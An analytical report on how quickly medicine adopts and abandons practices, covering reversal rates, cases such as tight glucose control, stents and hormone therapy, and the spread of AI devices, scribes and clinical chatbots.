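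Rogers's five attributes leave out urgency, payment and who has the authority to decide, although he discussed types of decision elsewhere. *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* describes a later model for health services by Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues, which adds the organisation, its outside environment and the process of implementation. With so many factors, some will always fit whatever happened. La and colleagues scored the COVID-19 drugs on a similar list and added factors until the ranking matched what had happened, so the match does not test the list. Schmidtke and colleagues found that cost was an obstacle for all three trials whose findings hospitals did not follow, but also for one whose findings they did.

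How quickly a hospital adopts an AI tool probably depends most on whether one clinician can use it without anyone else changing their work, and whether the tool it would replace is already good enough. A low price helps, as the slow spread of some expensive drugs shows, but hand washing also spread slowly even though it costs little.

### The case for waiting

Hydroxychloroquine met most of the conditions for rapid change, even though it did not work against COVID-19. Laboratory reports suggested it might stop the virus, and on 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised its emergency use. That spring it reached 87% of ventilated patients in the hospital records analysed in *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Zalocusky, Rizzo et al., 2021). In the veterans' hospitals, its use in intensive care had fallen to 3.9% by mid-May, after a preprint reported worse outcomes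 with high doses of a related drug. On 5 June, RECOVERY's investigators announced that they had found no benefit.

Besides the useless prescriptions, the hydroxychloroquine episode produced trials that competed with trials of other drugs for money and patients, as Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024) recount in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*. By August 2020 researchers had registered more than 250 of these trials, about one in six of all COVID-19 trials. Ivermectin is the other common example of hasty adoption. Thomson and colleagues use it to argue for "strategic delay", taking time to clarify the evidence and adapt a practice before spreading it. The veterans' doctors rarely prescribed ivermectin, so most of the hasty prescribing happened elsewhere.

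Stent repair of aneurysms is a less notorious and perhaps better example of how quick, visible benefits speed adoption, whether or not harms appear later. Fewer patients died in the first month than after open surgery, and patients had less pain and went home sooner. Surgeons, patients and managers all liked it. But the 15-year follow-up found that after eight years, patients with stents were dying at a higher rate than those who had open surgery.

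In 1852, a medical editor introducing *Discussion on Anæsthesia* wrote that the Pennsylvania Hospital's policy seemed to be to wait until observations made elsewhere had settled whether anaesthetics were safe. A hospital that does this contributes no evidence, and if every hospital did it, the question would go unanswered.

RECOVERY produced evidence quickly by testing drugs on patients whom hospitals were treating anyway. According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, it began recruiting on 19 March 2020 and had its dexamethasone result 89 days later. It tested hydroxychloroquine over the same months. A doctor who waited for RECOVERY before using either drug would have avoided hydroxychloroquine, which was useless, but gone three months without dexamethasone, which was useful. Glasziou and colleagues estimate that dexamethasone has probably saved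 between half a million and two million lives, so the three-month wait was a serious loss, but without the trial nobody would have known which drug to keep using.

### What reminders and guidelines can add

Hospitals can speed up a change, but the gains are usually modest. A meta-analysis cited by Balas and Boren, covering 1,547 clinicians and 54,693 patients, found a gain of 13.1 percentage points from reminders to doctors. The smallest gain was 5.8 points, for Pap smears. Longer programmes did no better than shorter ones. Reminders therefore seem to raise uptake once, by a fixed amount, so the early gain is a poor basis for forecasting permanently faster adoption.

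Giving doctors evidence when they make a decision can have a similar effect. In a randomised trial at five dialysis centres, some doctors received reports that combined data from their own practice with published research. Their patients chose or received peritoneal dialysis, which patients can do at home, in 15.3% of cases, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

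The effects of larger efforts are harder to judge. In *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic*, a committee for 22 hospitals issued 45 versions of its treatment guideline in about 14 months, and dexamethasone use varied little between large and small hospitals. But the study had no comparison group, and the veterans' hospitals changed just as quickly.

Reminders help doctors who already agree with the advice. They would have done little for Semmelweis, whose colleagues had heard his advice and rejected it.

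## How often are established practices reversed, and how long do they survive it?

When researchers test a practice that doctors already use and publish the result in a leading journal, they find it no better than an older or lesser alternative in 24% to 40% of cases. Reversed practices vary widely in how long they last. Prescriptions for a leading hormone pill for the menopause fell by two-thirds within a year of a bad trial result in 2002, but hospitals in England and Wales fitted slightly more stents for stable angina in 2019 than they had before a 2007 trial cast doubt on the procedure. Reversals matter for adoption lags because a long lag harms patients only if the practice works.

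### Two counts and their denominators

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one already in use. The established practice was no better than a lesser one in 146 of the 363 (40.2%) and better in 138 (38.0%). The other 79 were inconclusive.

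The remaining 981 articles tested something new, and in 756 of them (77%) the new practice beat the standard of care. New practices therefore succeeded about twice as often as old ones. This is probably because companies and researchers take a new treatment to a large trial when it looks promising and test an old one when they suspect that it doesn't work, so the gap is unlikely to hold across medicine as a whole.

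Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, who worked on that count, also worked on a larger one with Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), they added *JAMA* and the *Lancet*, counted only randomised trials, and found 396 reversals.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and years | *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | *JAMA* and *Lancet*, 2003–2017; *New England Journal*, 2011–2017 |
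| Articles or trials on a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 |
| Of these, on an established practice | 363 (27%) | 1,644 (54%) |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 |
| Reversals as a share of all | 11% | 13% |
| Reversals as a share of those on an established practice | 40% | 24% |

The share of established practices that failed fell from 40% to 24%. The 13% figure can't be compared with the 40% because it includes trials of new practices, which cannot be reversals. But the share of trials that the researchers classed as testing an established practice doubled, which suggests that they used a looser definition or that the two added journals publish more such trials. Either would lower the reversal rate without any change in medicine.

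### How a trial became a reversal

Herrera-Perez and colleagues had two people read each trial independently, and a third settled disagreements. A practice counted as established if a guideline recommended it or if the team could show people used it outside research, even intermittently. A result counted as negative if the trial missed its main goal, or if it measured an outcome such as survival or quality of life and did not show the practice was superior. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to be better.

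This left 415 tentative reversals. For each one, the team looked for a systematic review of the same question, preferably a recent one. They dropped 19 cases because a review contradicted the trial. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive for 109, and the other 78 had no review. Four physicians then checked the list. If only the confirmed reversals count, the share of trials of established practices that found a reversal falls from 24% to 13%.

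Compression stockings after a stroke are a clear case of a reversed practice. National guidelines recommended thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, although hardly anyone had tested them in stroke patients. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10.0% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

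Other cases are much less clear, because a trial can fail to show a benefit that exists. The list includes a British trial of yearly mammograms in 160,921 women in their forties. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the result counted as negative under the coding rules. Since 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended mammograms every two years from age 40.

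Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe the 396 reversals as practices, but they counted trials, so the same practice can appear more than once. Off-pump bypass surgery, which surgeons perform on a beating heart, appears twice among the twenty examples they summarise. And 13% of the reversals concern vitamins, supplements or food, which people often take without consulting a doctor.

### Why 40% is not the share of medicine that is wrong

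The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that these researchers reviewed published studies, not medical practice. Somebody has to doubt a practice before paying for a trial of it, so nobody runs a randomised trial of setting broken legs.

The funding of these trials is some evidence of this selection. Industry alone funded only 9.1% of the 396 reversal trials, compared with 35–49% of the trials in the main American registry between 2006 and 2014. A company has little reason to test a product that already sells well, so trials of established practices come mostly from public bodies and charities, which presumably choose practices whose benefit they consider uncertain.

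An example with assumed numbers shows how little the 40% reveals about medicine as a whole. Let s be the share of practices that researchers have tested, r the share of tested practices that fail, and u the share of untested practices that would fail if somebody tested them. The share of all practices that don't work is then

w = s × r + (1 − s) × u

Suppose researchers have tested 100 of 1,000 established medical practices, and 40 of them failed. If 5% of the 900 untested practices are also useless, that adds 45, for a total of 85, or 8.5% of all 1,000. If 20% are useless, the total is 22%. It reaches 40% only if untested practices fail as often as the doubtful ones that researchers chose to test. If 24% of the tested practices had failed instead of 40%, each of these totals would be only 1.6 points lower, because the total depends mostly on the failure rate among untested practices, which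 nobody has measured.

Journals add a further distortion, because a trial that overturns common practice is often more newsworthy than one that confirms it. Suppose that a quarter of all trials of established practices find that the practice fails, and that leading journals are twice as likely to publish those trials as the others. For every 100 trials, the 25 failures get double weight and the 75 successes don't, so failures make up 50 / (50 + 75) = 40% of the trials those journals publish.

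The true share could also be higher than the published one, because u may be large in specialties that run few trials. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that reversals are infrequent in that field's guidelines. This may be because the practices are sound, but most of the recommendations rest on low-quality evidence such as expert opinion, and researchers may rarely test them rigorously. Specialist societies can also be slow to accept evidence against what their members do.

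### Following findings forward

The reversal counts come from trials of doubted practices that doctors were already using. Following a set of published findings over time to see which ones last gives different results.

*Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, compared the results of 408 randomised trials from the early 2000s with what DynaMed, an online reference for clinicians, reported on the same topics in 2019. A service for family doctors had selected the trials as valid and relevant to patients. The evidence had changed direction for 35 of them, or 9% (confidence interval 6% to 12%).

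In 17 of those 35, the change was from negative to positive. For example, a 2003 trial of dexamethasone in children with sore throats found no important effect, but a 2009 review of eight trials found that steroids brought pain relief about six hours sooner. Only the other 18, or 4.4% of all the trials, had recommended something that doctors would later have had reason to stop.

The 9% is probably too low, because Ruchon and colleagues counted a finding as stable even if nobody had studied the question again. Three of them are paid to write the service's summaries, so they had an interest in showing that its choices hold up. Still, the large gap between 4.4% and 24% makes sense, because the service picked only trials with sound methods and outcomes that matter to patients, whereas doctors adopted many of the reversed practices before anyone had run a good trial.

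The quality of the original evidence also made a large difference in Ioannidis (2005). *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* examined the 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that had been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. Larger or better-controlled studies later contradicted seven of the claims, found a much weaker or more limited effect for another seven, and supported 20. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Of the 34 claims that other researchers tested, 41% were wrong or exaggerated.

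Later research contradicted or weakened the findings of five of the six highly cited studies that had not randomised their patients, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Six studies is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Less-cited studies from the same journals and years held up about as well as the highly cited ones.

A sound practice can also become a poor one. Ruchon and colleagues give the example of daily aspirin for people who have never had a heart attack. As smoking declined and heart disease became less common, fewer people stood to benefit, while the risk of bleeding remained. Beta blockers after a heart attack, one of the nine practices behind the 17-year figure, may be another example. They saved lives in the trials of the early 1980s, but modern trials in patients whose hearts still pump well have given conflicting results.

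### Years of use before anyone checks

*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals in three leading cancer journals between 2009 and 2018. Drugs were the most common type, at 44%. The practices had been in use for a median of nine years when the reversal appeared, ranging from one year to 50. Adoption often takes longer than nine years, so a trial may well refute a practice while it is still spreading.

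Doctors gave lidocaine to people who had just had a heart attack for much longer, about 25 years. The drug, better known as a local anaesthetic, suppresses the abnormal heart rhythms that kill many of these patients, so it seemed bound to save lives. When Antman's group pooled the trials in 1992, they found no evidence from any point in those 25 years that it reduced deaths. Many textbooks and review articles had nevertheless recommended it while neglecting thrombolytic drugs.

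The case for lidocaine rested on a plausible mechanism and an effect that doctors could see on a heart monitor. Such evidence can mislead. In a 1989 trial of the related drugs encainide and flecainide, which also suppress abnormal heartbeats, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

### Tight glucose control

Patients in intensive care often have high blood sugar. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that surgical patients were less likely to die if staff used insulin to keep their blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, about the normal fasting level. Critical care organisations pushed hospitals to adopt the practice, and national campaigns included it in their "bundles" of measures for hospitals to carry out together. In 2006 the Leuven researchers failed to reproduce the result in their own medical intensive care unit, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest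 for doctors. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a trial with 6,104 patients, found that 27.5% died within 90 days under the tight target, compared with 24.9% under a looser one.

*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had a first-day blood sugar level in the tight range. That share then grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter, which works out to about 27% by the time of NICE-SUGAR. At that pace, the share would have reached half of patients about 16 years after the Leuven trial. After NICE-SUGAR, it stayed the same for the remaining three and a half years of data.

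This measure is imperfect because it records patients' blood sugar rather than the target staff were aiming for, and 17.2% of patients were in the tight range before anyone recommended it. Dangerously low blood sugar became 22.4% less common immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so some units probably reduced their most aggressive dosing. But if staff had abandoned the practice, the share in the tight range should have fallen towards 17%.

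In the NICE-SUGAR trial, tight glucose control increased deaths by 2.6 percentage points, about as much as dexamethasone later reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients. Doctors took up dexamethasone within days, but American intensive care units hardly reacted to NICE-SUGAR, even though abandoning tight control would have saved work. The Society of Hospital Medicine reports one hospital's estimate that each glucose measurement took seven minutes of nursing time, or nearly three hours a day for a patient who needs hourly checks.

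Hayley Gershengorn, an intensive care doctor, told a conference that her colleagues are slow to abandon practices because "this means admitting we were wrong before", according to *Keep calm and stop what you're doing*. Written protocols may matter as much as pride. Once a hospital has put a target into its protocols, nurses and doctors who follow them continue the practice without deciding to, and somebody has to rewrite the document to stop it.

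According to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, intensive care units in the two countries had never adopted tight control of blood glucose, despite the recommendations, and already kept patients at about the level of the NICE-SUGAR control group.

### Stents for stable angina

Stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with effort because narrowed arteries limit the heart's blood supply. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. COURAGE, a trial published in 2007, found that adding stents to good drug treatment did not prevent deaths or heart attacks in these patients. ORBITA, published in 2017, compared stents with a placebo procedure and found no significant difference in symptoms or in how long patients could exercise.

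In *Rates of Elective Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in England and Wales*, Rashid, Stevens and colleagues (2022) used a registry of almost every stent procedure in the National Health Service. The rate of planned procedures for stable angina was 50.7 per 100,000 people in 2006 and 58.4 in 2019. Comparisons of the year before each trial with the year after showed no change, but their confidence intervals are wide enough to include a fall of a quarter or more. The flat trend over 14 years still makes a lasting fall very unlikely. Even the five hospitals that had recruited patients for ORBITA carried on as before.

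The share of these patients who had no angina rose from 5.1% to 9.2%, and the share with no sign of poor blood flow on a heart tracing or scan rose from 46% to 71%. The second increase is probably less bad than it looks, because some of the later patients had a better test. Over the same years, doctors went from using pressure wires, which measure blood flow inside the artery itself, in 6% of procedures to using them in 27%.

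In the United States, stent procedures (PCI) for stable disease fell by 60% between 2006 and 2011, according to *Having the COURAGE to include PCI in shared decision-making for stable angina*. Pay doesn't explain in any obvious way why the fall was larger than in England, because American cardiologists often earn more if they do more procedures and NHS doctors don't. American doctors may have had more doubtful cases to drop. Practice in England was perhaps already closer to what the trial supported, although Rashid and colleagues doubt this because so many patients had no symptoms.

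Doctors also had some reason to keep using stents. In COURAGE, patients who got stents had better symptom relief than the others from three months to two years, according to the same article. In 2023 the ORBITA team reported a second placebo-controlled trial, in which stents did relieve angina in patients who were not taking drugs for it. The trials overturned the belief that stents prolong life in stable disease, but left open the possibility that they relieve symptoms.

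### Vertebroplasty and hormone therapy

In vertebroplasty, a doctor injects cement into a broken vertebra to relieve pain. The number of Medicare patients who had it rose from about 14,000 in 2001 to 30,000 in 2009, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In August 2009 two trials compared it with a sham procedure and found no difference in pain.

In Florida hospital and outpatient surgery records up to 2012, the rate of vertebroplasty fell to about half of what it would otherwise have been. Kyphoplasty, a variant that neither trial had tested, fell by 40%. Surgeons and other specialists cut their vertebroplasties by 73%, but interventional radiologists, who specialise in image-guided procedures, made no significant change. Radiologists did most of the vertebroplasties among Medicare patients, so they had the most income and experience at stake. They may also have been more convinced that it worked,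 and we can't separate the two explanations using these records.

Some specialists think the retreat from vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty harmed patients, because Medicare patients who had one of these procedures lived longer than those who didn't. But doctors tend not to operate on the frailest patients, who would have died sooner anyway. The Medicare comparison is also non-randomised, like the studies that held up so poorly in Ioannidis's sample.

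Hormone therapy is the fastest of these reversals. Many doctors believed that replacing the hormones women lose at menopause would protect them from heart disease, partly because of the Nurses' Health Study, one of the non-randomised studies in Ioannidis's sample. Annual US prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, which covered about 15 million women. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative ended its trial of combined oestrogen and progestin early, after enrolling 16,608 women, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The harms included heart disease, strokes and breast cancer.

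*National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) found that prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, fell by 66% between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, fell by 33% over the same period, even though the trial had not yet reported on oestrogen alone. The projected total for 2003 was 57 million prescriptions, so four years of growth were lost in about a year. Use also fell in several other countries, including Australia, Britain, Spain and Canada, according to *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea*.

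The decline continued for almost two decades. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimates that 26.9% of postmenopausal American women used hormones in 1999 and 4.7% by early 2020. This was probably an overreaction. The trial tested whether hormones prevent chronic disease, and its participants were 63 on average. Hormones remain the most effective treatment for hot flushes, which mostly affect younger women, and many of those women presumably went without hormones.

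Prescribing has started to recover. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends* (Sarnak, 2026) reports on a Johns Hopkins University analysis of 103,488 patients, in which the rate had reached 28 prescriptions per 1,000 patients by 2024 and rose to 61 in the first quarter of 2026. The rise began before the FDA removed its most prominent warning from these drugs in November 2025. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) describes a growing consensus that women should get treatment for these symptoms rather than have to endure them. It took more than 20 years to separate the use that the trial had refuted from the one it hadn't.

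### Is de-adoption slower than adoption?

People who study de-adoption often assume that it is slower than adoption, and they usually cite tight glucose control as evidence. *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015), a summary from the American College of Physicians, reports this pattern. The other cases fit it less well.

| Practice | Evidence against it | Trend before | Change afterwards |
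|---|---|---|---|
| Combined hormone pill (Prempro), US | 2002 | Rapid growth, then flat | Down 66% within a year |
| Stents for stable disease, US | 2007 | Unclear | Down 60% from 2006 to 2011 |
| Vertebroplasty, Florida | 2009 | Doubled in eight years among Medicare patients | Down about half by 2012, compared with the expected rate |
| Tight glucose control, US intensive care | 2009 | Slow growth | None by 2012 |
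| Stents for stable angina, England and Wales | 2007 and 2017 | Flat | None by 2019 |

Use of hormone therapy and vertebroplasty fell faster than it had risen, and doctors stopped using hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 within weeks. So there is no general rule that medicine abandons practices slowly. The glucose study is weaker evidence for such a rule than it seems, because doctors were also slow to adopt the practice it examined.

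Patients may account for much of the difference. A woman who read in 2002 that her pills might cause breast cancer could stop taking them that day without asking anyone, whereas an intensive care patient doesn't know what blood sugar level the nurses are aiming for. Evidence of harm also probably prompts faster change than evidence of uselessness, though NICE-SUGAR shows that harm isn't always enough, and use of vertebroplasty fell by half after the trials showed only that it didn't relieve pain.

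Five cases can't settle the question, and there is little systematic evidence beyond them. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, found 109 relevant publications, only two of which discussed how to keep a practice from coming back. Active efforts to change what clinicians do seemed to work best, but only one of the 109 was a randomised trial. Gnjidic and Elshaug (2015), in *De-adoption and its 43 related terms*, a commentary on that review, argue that researchers have become better at listing low-value practices than at testing whether campaigns against them work. They also warn that de-adoption is far from implementation in reverse. Their example is antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia, which remain in wide use despite strong evidence of harm.

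### What reversals mean for lag estimates

Quick adoption is a gain only if the practice works, and if it doesn't, the cost depends on how long people take to give it up. Suppose a new practice has a probability p of working. A trial would settle the question in d years, and after a bad result doctors would need another T years to abandon the practice. Each year of use brings a benefit b if the practice works and a harm h if it doesn't. Adopting it now is better than waiting for the trial if

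p × d × b > (1 − p) × (d + T) × h

Suppose a trial takes three years and b and h are equal. If doctors would drop a failed practice immediately, early adoption is worthwhile when the practice is more likely than not to work. If they would take nine years to drop it, its chance of working has to be above 80%. This calculation understates the case for adopting early because it assumes that everyone would adopt the practice as soon as a trial succeeded, which they usually don't, but slow abandonment is still a strong reason against adopting early.

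Studies of adoption lags mostly leave out reversals, because they start from practices researchers already consider worthwhile. A forecaster who expects hospitals to adopt AI tools less hesitantly than earlier technology should also ask how quickly they would remove one that turned out to harm patients. A tool built into a hospital's protocols, as glucose targets have been, could stay in use for years after the evidence for it is overturned.

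The slow adoption of tight glucose control in American medicine spared many patients a treatment that made them more likely to die. Its use rose from 17% to about 27% of patients in more than seven years, which would look like a failure in a dataset of adoption lags. Units in Australia and New Zealand that ignored the recommendation to use it did better still.

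## How fast is AI entering medicine?

AI tools that doctors can start using on their own have spread through American medicine in two or three years, but AI tests that need new equipment, a billing code or a different division of work were still rare several years after the regulator allowed them. An average for "AI in medicine" would combine three kinds of product that have spread at very different speeds: devices that interpret scans and other tests, software that drafts visit notes, and chatbots that answer doctors' questions.

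### Cleared devices

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Of these, 1,230 are for radiology and 154 for the heart and blood vessels. The FDA authorised 18 devices in 2016, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. The true total is probably higher. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list isn't comprehensive.

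Clearance is weak evidence that a device is in use, because hospitals may never buy it. All but 61 of the devices came through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial.

Insurance claims are a better guide to use, because American doctors bill with codes, some of which exist only for AI. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, searched 16 billion claims from 2015 to mid-2023. The FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices by then, but only 16 AI procedures had a code, and two of those had more than 10,000 claims. One estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan (67,306 claims), and the other checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease (15,097). Most of the codes were only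 about a year old, which partly explains the low numbers.

Later counts show fast growth from a very small base. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 AI services in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023 among 16 million privately insured adults. Three-quarters of all the services were the coronary test, and about one patient in 1,900 received any AI service over the six years. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that Medicare claims rose from 4,135 to 157,956 over the same period. The 2023 claims covered 104,769 people, fewer than one in 500 of Medicare's roughly 65 million members. A Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads heart tracings may have produced some of that year's increase.

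Medicare also refuses many of the bills. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports that radiologists submitted 83,392 AI services from 2018 to 2023 and Medicare paid for 47%. Its yearly figures imply that Medicare paid for about 78% between 2019 and 2022 but only 32% in 2023, when submissions reached 53,586. The coronary test made up 91% of the services Medicare paid for. Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* blames the vendors, most of whom haven't run the clinical studies that a permanent payment code requires.

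These counts understate AI use because they miss AI that nobody bills for separately, such as software built into a scanner. They also stop in 2023, and use may have grown a lot since.

The AI check for diabetic eye disease has the clearest dates. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the main trial finished in 2017, the FDA authorised the software in 2018 and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care supported it in 2020. It got its billing code in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* describes an analysis covering 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had an AI check. That is less than one percentage point a year since the trial, which is slower than any of Balas and Boren's nine procedures. The comparison is a little unfair, because many diabetics already have an ordinary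 eye exam and don't need this one.

### Software that writes visit notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one of the most common, went on sale in 2023.

By June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest electronic records system, had adopted an AI scribe, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). That 62.6% includes health systems that were still installing the software, and it counts every hospital in a system as an adopter if the system adopted a scribe. Only 42% of US hospitals use Epic, so the national figure would be 27% if no other hospital had a scribe. For comparison, a survey cited by IntuitionLabs found that 31.5% of hospitals used any generative AI in 2024.

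Nonprofit hospitals were more likely to adopt scribes than for-profit ones (70.2% against 28.8%, after adjusting for other differences). Perhaps for-profit owners doubted that they would pay for themselves.

A smaller share of doctors than of hospitals has adopted AI. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026, 28% said they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). For any professional use, including translation and research summaries, the share was 81%, up from 38% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The answers are self-reported, and doctors who like AI may have been more willing to respond.

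Trials suggest AI scribes save a modest amount of time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. 24x7, a trade magazine, reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds with a scribe called Nabla and by 18 seconds in the comparison group. The 23-second difference adds up to about eight minutes over 20 patients.

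A second randomised trial gave AI scribes to 66 clinicians in three waves. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, while UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports 30 minutes. Clinicians also reported less exhaustion.

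The largest comparison of clinicians with and without AI scribes covered five American hospitals over more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that those with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, or 10% less, and saw half an extra patient a week. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes, according to TechTarget. They chose to use it that often, and those with the most to gain probably used it most.

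### Chatbots for doctors

The best-documented chatbot for clinicians is OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with citations to journals. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The figures come from an October 2026 *JAMA* paper by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. They analysed the platform's own records, and three of them work for OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes.

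In May 2026 the company told NBC News that about 650,000 US doctors, nearly two-thirds of the total, actively used the tool, according to Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026). But the *JAMA* study found that only 556,200 physicians had used it at any point in the 30 months to June. That is still a little over half of US doctors, if the company's "two-thirds" implies a total of about a million.

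The company also says more than 40% of US doctors consult it daily. I find that hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, in which 39% of doctors said they used AI from any company to summarise research and standards of care. That share was 6% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. A logistic curve through the 2023 and 2026 figures takes about five years to go from 10% to 90%, roughly as long as SGLT2 inhibitors took among cardiologists. Doctors may not think of asking a chatbot a question as "summarising research", so the survey could understate use.

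Doctors seem to use OpenEvidence like a good reference book. It received 27 million clinical queries in April 2026, about 40 per user, or two per working day. About a third of physicians' questions are about treatment, and fewer than one in seven are about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions are outside the clinician's own field. Doctors less than ten years out of medical school use it most.

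The chatbot is free for doctors, drug and device companies fund it through advertising, and signing up takes only the identification number that every licensed clinician has, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). No hospital committee has to approve it. Jena contrasts this with electronic health records, whose adoption "only really occurred after government regulation".

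### One doctor or a whole clinic

| Product | Start | Latest measured use | Basis of the figure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI check for diabetic eye disease | 2017 (trial) | Under 5% of diabetic patients, 2019–2023 | Analysis of patients over time | Clinic, eye specialist and insurer |
| AI scribes | 2023 (launch) | 28% of doctors, early 2026 | Medical association's survey | Hospital buys, doctor uses |
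| OpenEvidence | January 2024 (first data) | Over half of doctors at least once, by June 2026 | Company's records | Doctor |

Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, offers an explanation for this pattern, using AI scribes in England's National Health Service as the running example. He distinguishes tools that help whoever adopts them from tools that help only when a whole clinic changes how it works. A scribe can be either, depending on how it is used. A doctor who uses one to finish notes sooner benefits immediately. But in its ten-year plan, the government wants scribes to help raise efficiency by 2% a year, which requires new appointment patterns, a new booking template and administrative staff who work differently.

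In his model each doctor rejects the tool, adopts it partially (to save time on notes) or adopts it genuinely (and reorganises their work around it). Doctors copy colleagues who are doing better. Genuine adoption beats partial adoption when

αΦ(e) > (c_G − c_P) + (b_P − b_G)

Here Φ(e) is the clinic-wide benefit, which stays near zero until effective adoption e passes a threshold, and α is the share of that benefit a doctor keeps. Genuine and partial adoption have costs c_G and c_P and immediate private benefits b_G and b_P.

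Suppose partial adoption saves a doctor 20 minutes a day and takes 5 minutes of extra effort, while reorganising saves 10 and takes 35. Reorganising then leaves the doctor 40 minutes worse off than partial adoption, before counting any share of the clinic's gain. If a fully reorganised clinic would free 60 minutes per doctor and management lets doctors keep 30, no doctor will reorganise, even if all the others have. If doctors keep 50, each does better by reorganising, but only once the clinic has achieved four-fifths of the potential gain. Doctors may also expect management to break its promise and fill the freed time with more patients, and the temptation to do so grows with the size of the gain.

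The paper contains no adoption data, and Ercole hasn't estimated any of these quantities for a real clinic. The model also leaves out that a hospital could impose a new booking template. But it assumes that partial adopters get none of the clinic-wide gain, and if they could share in it without reorganising, the trap would be harder to escape.

The American scribe data look a lot like partial adoption. Clinicians saved 16 minutes a day, or about 80 minutes in a five-day week. That is enough time for several appointments, but they saw only half an extra patient a week. Many probably went home earlier instead, which is good for them but won't shorten waiting lists.

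Hospitals bought AI scribes quickly, so institutional purchasing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Changing who does what is harder. A clinic that offers the AI eye check has to photograph retinas itself, let software make a diagnosis that an eye specialist used to make, and refer the patients it flags. Medicare's 2021 rate for this was about $45. The rate for the coronary test was about $930, and the test analyses a scan the patient is already having. Those differences may explain why the coronary test dominates the claims, though its billing code also had a three-year head start.

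The comparison has a serious weakness. The device claims data end in 2023, just before chatbot use took off, and the chatbots run on much more capable models than the devices. Some of the difference in speed may come from better technology rather than easier adoption.

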